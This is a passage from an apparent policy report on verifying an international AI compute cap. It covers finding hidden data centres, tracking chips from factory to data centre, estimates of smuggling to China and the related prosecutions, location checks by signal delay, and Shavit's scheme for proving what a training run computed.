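### What carries over to AI chips

The best reason to expect an AI cap to work better than the supercomputer limits is that AI chips are easier to separate from ordinary computing. In the 1990s companies built supercomputers from the same kinds of processor as office machines. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that "the secret here is the chips, it's not the box", and the United States had largely stopped controlling chips in 1989. To control supercomputers properly, it would have had to control personal computers too, which an AI cap can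 exempt.

AI chips look much less controllable on some of the Stanford study's other tests. They are small and easy to resell, and far more are in use than the few thousand units at which the study predicted tracking would become difficult. By that standard, a cap that relies on knowing where every chip is would need far better records than the supercomputer trade ever kept. People have already smuggled AI chips despite the current export controls.

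The size of the cluster matters just as much. In 1998, the combined rating of five desktop PCs matched the limit for military users, and 17 or 18 matched the limit for civilians, few enough for anybody to hide. A cluster big enough for frontier training is much harder to hide, but that helps inspectors only under the looser proposals. Under MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips, they would again have to look for equipment that fits in a small room.

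Most of the AI proposals avoid the basic mistake of the 1990s. They limit the total computing in a training run or in a group of connected chips, so a developer cannot legally avoid the limit by splitting a big machine into small ones. But while a customs officer can check a computer's speed, nobody can tell at the border what its owner will later connect it to. A limit on clusters therefore depends on inspection after the sale, which was the weakest part of the old system.

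A treaty could improve on the American export limits, which restricted what American companies could sell but had required buyers to agree to very little. China and Russia had no reason to help the United States keep them behind, especially since the limits did not apply to American weapons laboratories. The parties to a treaty would all accept the same limit and could demand evidence that the others were complying. They might still cheat, but refusing to admit inspectors would at least violate the treaty.

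People who wanted looser American limits constantly argued that other suppliers would fill the gap. Reinsch, an official who held this view, predicted that if the United States shut its companies out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European firms would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. That was a guess, and AI chips are much harder to make, so new rivals would probably need longer. But foreign firms would have the same incentive to replace American suppliers, and a treaty would remove it only if every country that can make the chips joined. Even a broad agreement can be weak. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's sale.

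The limits on supercomputers also had a different purpose from a cap on AI training. The United States wanted to stay ahead, so it could raise the limit as its own machines improved and still claim to be keeping its lead. An AI cap is supposed to stop everyone at a particular level. If negotiators doubled it every year to keep up with the market, as happened with the export limit, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^27 in ten years.

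## Finding undeclared data centres

American officials who checked on exported supercomputers in the late 1990s had a list of addresses to visit. Inspectors under an AI treaty would also get a list, but they would have to find any data centres missing from it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones.

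Heat is the main sign of a hidden data centre. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the owner has to remove from the building. Cooling a hundred thousand chips takes machinery that a satellite can photograph, while ordinary air conditioning is enough for a hundred.

### What gives a data centre away

A modern rack of AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that fans alone cannot cool such a rack. Liquid carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers, which usually stand outside or on the roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts look for this cooling equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size is unlikely to have all three.

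The analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

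Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Satellite pictures are better for studying a known site than for finding a new one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but images showed that the foundations were still unfinished that month. The report also warns that even very large data centres may look too generic for an analyst to pick out without knowing where they are. Epoch AI usually first learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story,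 a social media post or an existing database. It learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. Its analysts then searched the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW, so a steady load of 10 MW need not come from AI. Inspectors would also need the utility's help to see the records, which leave out any power a site generates itself.

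Permits and company documents often reveal more than photographs. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacity. Analysts can compare these documents with photographs. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. This method works well for companies that apply for permits, even if they sometimes violate them, but a secret military site might not apply for any.

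Intelligence agencies have other methods, but two of the obvious ones are weak. Intercepting a site's communications reveals little about training, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. Ground sensors can detect vibration from cooling equipment, even at underground sites. Because somebody has to place them nearby, they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

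People are probably a better source than photographs, partly because they can report what a computer is used for. About 3,000 workers were on site at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Texas in July 2025, and projects of that size involve several organisations, which makes it hard to vet everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as "likely to be effective" for checking many kinds of claim. But small sites employ fewer people who might talk, and an engineer in a police state takes a much greater risk by talking than one in California.

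### How the signal fades with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what sites of different sizes would look like, assuming that each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt. The table adds the time each site would need to reach the lowest and highest proposed training limits if its chips ran at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
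|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | many large chillers or cooling towers | 9 hours | 13 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | a group of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 4 days | 11 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel | 39 days | 107 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | 13 months | over 1,000 years |

Data centres become much harder to detect below 10,000 H100-equivalents because their cooling equipment changes. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those outside supermarkets and mid-sized offices. A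 100-kilowatt installation fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Inspectors looking for smaller sites also have more places to search. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They were 70% confident in that range but thought it was probably too low, because their data missed many corporate and Chinese sites. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 MW. An inspection team that visited two sites a week would need about 13 years to visit 1,325 and nearly 300 years to visit 30,000. Several teams could manage the 1,325 larger sites. But an undeclared site might not be on anyone's list of data centres, and the United States alone has millions of ordinary commercial buildings with room for a 0.1 MW load.

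The direct evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites Clymer tested or how often his classifier mistook another building for a data centre. False alarms matter a great deal in a search. If the software scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to check 10,000 false alarms to find perhaps a thousand real data centres. The Federation of American Scientists says that automated detection of data centres "remains primarily conceptual at present". That is compatible with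 Clymer's result if recognising a data centre in a picture is much easier than searching a whole country for one.

The conversion from megawatts to chips is also rough, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. With such chips, a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 21 MW and would be easier to see. At Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre with the most computing power in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, each H100-equivalent needs only about 0.85 kilowatts, so a hidden site of the same size would need about 8.5 MW and would be harder to see. Satellites detect heat and buildings, so the amount of computing power that can go undetected will grow as chips become more efficient.

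How much sites too small for satellites to find reliably matter depends on the cap. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, such a site would need more than a decade to breach it, although several might combine their work. Under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could breach it in under six weeks. A cluster just over the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be invisible from orbit.

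### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach is to start with the number of chips that factories have made and subtract those whose owners are known. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to specific companies. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

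These "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates chip sales mainly from the chipmakers' reported revenue rather than a count of the hardware, then divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The estimates for China leave out smuggled chips, which are the ones an inspector would most want to find. The uncertainty is large even for well-known owners. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPU chips amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for fourteen sites of 100,000 each.

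Tracing a chip to a company does not show where the chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million. That percentage comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with 2.5 million H100-equivalents when the world total was about 15 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates the share at 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

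The research group Epoch AI, using mostly public sources, roughly tripled its coverage in 13 months, while the number of chips was growing quickly. This suggests that the low 2025 figure reflected how few sites the group had studied more than any limit on what it could find. An intelligence agency with a bigger budget could presumably do better. But Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and expects to have missed many below 100 MW. Most of the owners were not trying to hide their data centres, and some had announced them in press releases.

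Koopmanschap and Barten also use the ownership figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in 39 days at 30% of peak speed. If they were all in one place, they would need about a gigawatt of power, nearly as much as the largest known AI data centre, and satellites would probably find them. The greater worry is that someone might divide them among many sites.

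The estimate also assumes that a chip with a known owner is not in a hidden data centre. That is reasonable if the suspect is a small company buying chips quietly, but less so if it is a government, which could order a well-known company to hand over some of its chips.

### When the owner hides the site

The discussion so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

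The signals are reliable mainly because companies build data centres as cheaply and quickly as they can. An owner who cares more about secrecy than cost may build differently. Some data centres are hard to recognise even when the owner isn't trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one of these sites can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

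A government hiding a data centre can withhold permit and electricity records and close its airspace to foreign aircraft. Other countries would then have to rely on satellites and spies.

Using several methods at once should help. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing a site, and the chances were independent, then the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

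1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 78%

These percentages are only an illustration, and the methods of detection are probably not independent. A government that hid a building from satellites would probably be careful about its electricity use and staff as well, so the real chance of finding it would be lower than the formula suggests.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have little evidence. Their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single analysis of public data, by Clymer. That analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it does not rule out detecting smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe concealment as under-investigated. Clymer's result could therefore understate what agencies can find, but unless his sample included sites that somebody had tried to hide, it could also overstate how easily a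 state's hidden sites can be found.

Better heat sensors may make undeclared data centres easier to find. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can photograph heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests studying whether such images reveal working data centres. An owner can make a building look ordinary more easily than they can stop it giving off heat, but hospitals and factories give off heat too.

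### What cooperation adds

Two other reports are more hopeful about verification, largely because they rely on the inspected state's help. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this view even though they assume that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so the rules must cover small sites too. They expect satellites and spies to reveal only the "broad shape" of another country's activities, such as its investment in computing and power.

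In an earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Each state would declare its chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the hardware and install cameras to make sure none of it left. They think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given strong political will and some access.

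Neither report contradicts Koopmanschap and Barten, who also think detection matters mainly at the start. If inspectors could follow every newly made chip into a monitored building, they would only have to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. The opening declaration is therefore critical. Inspectors could compare it with the manufacturers' sales records, which should be much more accurate than estimates based on revenue. But the count would have to be very accurate, because an error of 1% in a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000, enough for two large secret sites. A government that expected a treaty could also set chips aside before the count.

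A cooperative state could also share electricity records, allow low-level flights and let inspectors interview staff, all of which a hostile state can refuse. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending auditors to work inside AI companies, most of which already log their computing jobs and record employees' screens. These auditors might notice if researchers or chips began to disappear from a company. They would be much less likely to notice a military programme that had its own staff and had bought its chips before the treaty.

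## Tracking new chips from factory to data centre

Finding a hidden data centre would do little good if its owner could fill another with new chips. Inspectors would therefore have to follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. This should be feasible, because very few companies can make such chips. But several hundred thousand advanced AI chips have probably reached China illegally since the United States began restricting their sale there in October 2022.

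### Who makes the chips

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of an AI chip on a silicon wafer. A factory turns the wafer into processors, and a packaging plant joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data quickly. Other companies put the finished chips into servers and install the servers. The table shows who controls each step, and its first four rows are based on Koopmanschap and Barten.

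| Step | Who controls it in 2026 | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands) is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light | machines and their locations |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), for almost all advanced processors | wafers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | memory stacks sold to each packager |
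| Packaging | mostly TSMC | finished chips, by serial number |
| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell and others | servers and the chips inside them |
| Installation | cloud companies and other data-centre owners | working chips in each building |

Packaging is probably the best stage for the main count of chips, because before it there are only parts, and afterwards the chips spread out among many companies. Memory sales provide a check on the count. If memory makers sold 8 million stacks and packagers reported making 900,000 chips with eight stacks each, 800,000 stacks would be unexplained, enough for another 100,000 chips.

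Small errors in tracking new chips matter, as they do in the opening declaration of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Missing 1% of that shipment would leave the equivalent of 20,000 H100s unaccounted for.

A manufacturer can also count its chips correctly but record the wrong customer. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, but not who would end up with them.

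Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could close these gaps by tracking each chip, refusing transfers to unmonitored buyers and halting production at any factory they cannot monitor. They judge these measures technically sufficient today, but do not address legal, commercial or sovereignty objections.

### How a registry would work

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed a registry of exported AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would run it. Owners would have to report when they sold, destroyed or lost a chip. Every two weeks BIS would pick some chips at random and tell their owners to present them for inspection, perhaps by posting them to the nearest American trade office. The deadline would be too short for an owner to fetch a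 chip back from China. Staff would plug in each chip to read its identity and look for signs of tampering.

Random checks can reveal large-scale smuggling without anyone inspecting most of the chips. If N chips are missing out of S on the register, the number of checks that gives a probability p of picking at least one missing chip is:

ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, inspectors would need to check 229 chips at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. CNAS put the cost of such a programme at about $11 million a year.

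The number of checks needed rises quickly as the cap gets stricter. With 20 million chips on the register, inspectors would need about 4,600 checks to have the same chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips. To notice 16 missing chips, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, they would need about 2.9 million. Random sampling can therefore enforce a loose cap with relatively few checks, but not a strict one, although inspectors could improve their odds by concentrating on owners they suspect.

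A discrepancy in records can help investigators decide where to look, but it usually has more than one explanation. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared two sets of customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so could differences in how customs offices record goods that pass through a third country.

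Chips can also go missing from one company's stock. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. A registry would have flagged the other 50,000 much earlier, but someone would still have needed to find out whether they were in China, in a warehouse or on a ship.

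### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Running at 30% of peak speed, that many H100s in one place could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two months, though smugglers seem to have sold the chips to many buyers.

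Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It took the total from cases in indictments and news reports, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted it for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000.

The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring. The first depends on a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of smuggled chips. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the total from known cases, and Epoch AI treated them as separate. In December 2026 American prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, among others. If some chips were counted in both cases,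 the total is too high.

Other estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's, mainly because they are all so uncertain. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and estimated that about 140,000 chips had entered China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At one kilowatt each, that would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents, near the top of Epoch AI's range, although the figure may include chips smuggled in 2026.

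In 2023, CNAS hoped to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 smuggled chips entered China in 2025.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China, which American rules generally allow. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. A registry that listed only owners and locations would miss these rentals, so a treaty would also need records of users.

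### The prosecutions

The largest American case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use, and a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

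The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to satisfy auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, a security camera filmed two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Sam Shao, to the case. They say he used his companies to hide orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

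Taiwanese prosecutors have charged nine people over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, PBS reported in August 2026. The nine include two Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager accused of authorising the chips' release. Most such accusations remain unproven, but a plea deal in a smaller American case covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.

If the Super Micro allegations are true, they show that inspectors should not rely on labels. A working chip can prove its identity by answering an electronic challenge, which a dummy cannot do. The case is weaker evidence about how well a treaty would work, because the United States had no comprehensive registry and treaty inspectors might have permanent access to the buildings. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that American officials have followed some chips more closely, by hiding location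 trackers in the packaging of selected shipments and sometimes inside the servers.

### Changes in American policy

The American limit has also changed several times. The government tightened its original rules in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20 too. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then imposed its own limits on imports of the chip.

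In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, and a BIS rule in January 2026 let officials approve them case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so legal sales on that scale would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled up to the end of 2025. By December 2026 policy was tightening again, with a new interim rule from BIS and several bills in Congress.

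### Finding a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering messages from a server at a known location, called a landmark. The landmark sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than:

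5 × 200 ÷ 2 = 500 km

Even if the signal travelled in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 750 km. A landmark in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in southern Malaysia and not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away and from which a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. Replies to several landmarks narrow down the chip's location.

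Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, estimate that signal delay can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what American export controls mainly depend on, but not the building. A compute cap also has to deal with a government moving chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 30 km away, which signal delay would probably not reveal.

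The reply also proves only where the key is. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research warns that the security of current chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. The attacker could then leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the messages while the chip worked in China. If a chip doesn't answer, it may be broken, switched off or stolen, and the method can't show where it is. The method also doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the method, regards this as an advantage for privacy.

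CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that the best system would combine these signals with physical inspections to follow up leads. It says the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial" and that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that a trusted third party run the landmarks. A treaty between the United States and China would need landmarks that both governments trusted, which may be harder to arrange than the technology.

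### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require security mechanisms, such as location checks, on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

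The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism. The department could choose signal checks or settle for "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that Rehman is right.

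The bill is not yet law. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 9 December 2026) reported that the annual defence bill included language from it and two other chip-control bills. The defence bill nearly always passes, so some version of the requirement will probably take effect.

### Chips compared with uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and a state can do more with more of either. Governments already track shipments of nuclear material and measure the quantities before and after transit. The three propose that governments keep similar records for chips, issue licences that identify the recipient, and have inspectors confirm that obsolete chips are out of use.

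Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that manufacturers can design chips, unlike uranium, to report their location or stop working if someone moves them. But a chip emits no radiation for a border detector to pick up, and a foreign customer can use it over the internet. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a given model, while the amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb changes little. So a chip inventory that was accurate enough one year might be too rough a few years later.

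Hendrycks and colleagues also have a more limited aim than a compute cap. They want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and expect the great powers to restrain one another through threats of sabotage. They argue that China could share this aim, just as the United States wanted Russia to secure its nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. That is plausible, but a country that wants to keep chips from terrorists may not be willing to limit its own.

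### China's own chips

The supply chain is already becoming less concentrated in China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes fairly advanced processors using older lithography machines instead of ASML's newest ones. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity for such chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027. It estimated that 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. Huawei is also building its own factories.

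High-bandwidth memory probably limits Chinese AI chip production more than processors do. Chinese companies can finish only as many AI chips as they have memory for, and the three main suppliers are all foreign. The shortage should ease if the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands production in 2027 and 2028. Nobody outside China can be very sure how soon that will happen, so any date for the end of foreign control over the supply chain is a guess.

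Chinese chip production undermines a control imposed by the United States much more than it would undermine a cap that both countries accept. An American registry does not cover chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, and export restrictions give China a strong reason to make more of them. Under a shared cap, inspectors would also visit the Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain infeasible in the coming years because of their size and complexity. A second supply chain would therefore give inspectors some more large, known plants to visit.

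A shared cap would also change the incentives for smuggling. Selling chips in breach of American controls is not illegal in China. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would promise to stop such sales, and its police and customs records could help trace missing chips. The United States would have to accept inspections too, probably at more sites than China. In May 2025 it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026).

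The most dangerous cheat under a treaty would be a government, because it could order a factory to falsify its records and, unlike a smuggler, would not need front companies. Inspectors would need their own counts of wafers and memory stacks, because a false report from one plant might match a false report from the next. Breakout would also be easier for China if it no longer needed foreign chips, because it could leave the treaty without losing its supply.

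## Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors have traced a country's chips to monitored buildings, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. A rack used to train a forbidden model looks just like one used to answer customers' questions, and the same chips can do both.

The owner could prove what its chips are doing by showing inspectors its code, data and models, but it has good reasons to refuse. A rival who copied a frontier model would save the cost of training one, and some government data centres hold military secrets. So the owner has to convince a rival that a computation was lawful without letting the rival see it. Researchers have proposed several technical methods and tested a few, but none is ready for a treaty.

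### Shavit's scheme

Much of the later work builds on a design from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). It assumes an owner who will break the rule only if it can still appear to be keeping it. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies whatever part of a model's weights is in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the weights. The owner keeps the copy itself.
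2. The owner also keeps a history of each training run, called a training transcript. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. The inspectors receive only hashes of it.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides test it on a small "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both have vetted and that has no connection to the outside world.
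5. The same cluster checks the transcript against the rule, for instance by adding up the FLOP. The inspectors learn the result but never see the data.

The copies have to come at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

In the fourth step, the cluster re-runs only a few short stretches of the training, since repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run. For each stretch, it loads the weights recorded at one point, trains on the recorded data from there, and compares the result with the next recorded weights. The two sets of weights never match exactly, because small hardware errors make identical runs drift apart, so the inspectors have to accept some difference.

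The owner might be able to exploit this tolerance to forge a transcript that ends at the real weights but hides how they were produced. Researchers have already found such forgeries for proof of learning, the earlier method that Shavit adapted. His version has to withstand a stronger opponent, an owner who knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the training.

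Shavit suggests two defences. The owner would have to start every run from random weights generated by a known method, so that it could not report one long run as several short ones. The owner would also have to submit a hash of its settings and data before training, when it does not yet know which weights the chips will record. The second defence is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data from those attempts do not exist before training. Frontier developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so this gap is bigger than it was in 2023.

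In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated this kind of proof as needing research and development. Commercial versions have an easier task. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer hires a provider to train a model. After the provider has committed to its record of the training, a committee replays randomly chosen stretches, and the provider is paid only if every stretch passes. But the customer must first publish the initial model and the dataset, which a government or a frontier company is unlikely to do.

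### How many chips to inspect

The arithmetic is the same as for chips missing from a register. If a fraction *f* of the chips did forbidden work and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance of picking at least one of the misused chips is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are misused, 100 checks give a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and 300 checks give a 95% chance. If 0.1% are misused, 300 checks give a 26% chance. A cheat therefore wants to misuse a tiny share of a very large stock. It gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more opportunities to pick each one.

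Shavit applied this reasoning to a run of about 10^25 FLOP somewhere in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If the run takes 30 days at full speed, it needs:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^15 × 86,400 × 30) ≈ 1,290 chips

Each chip records its weights about once every ten days, so about 5% of these chips will have recorded nothing in a month. That leaves an effective share of about 0.00012. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the inspectors need:

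n = ln(1 − 0.9) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00012) ≈ 19,000 checks a month

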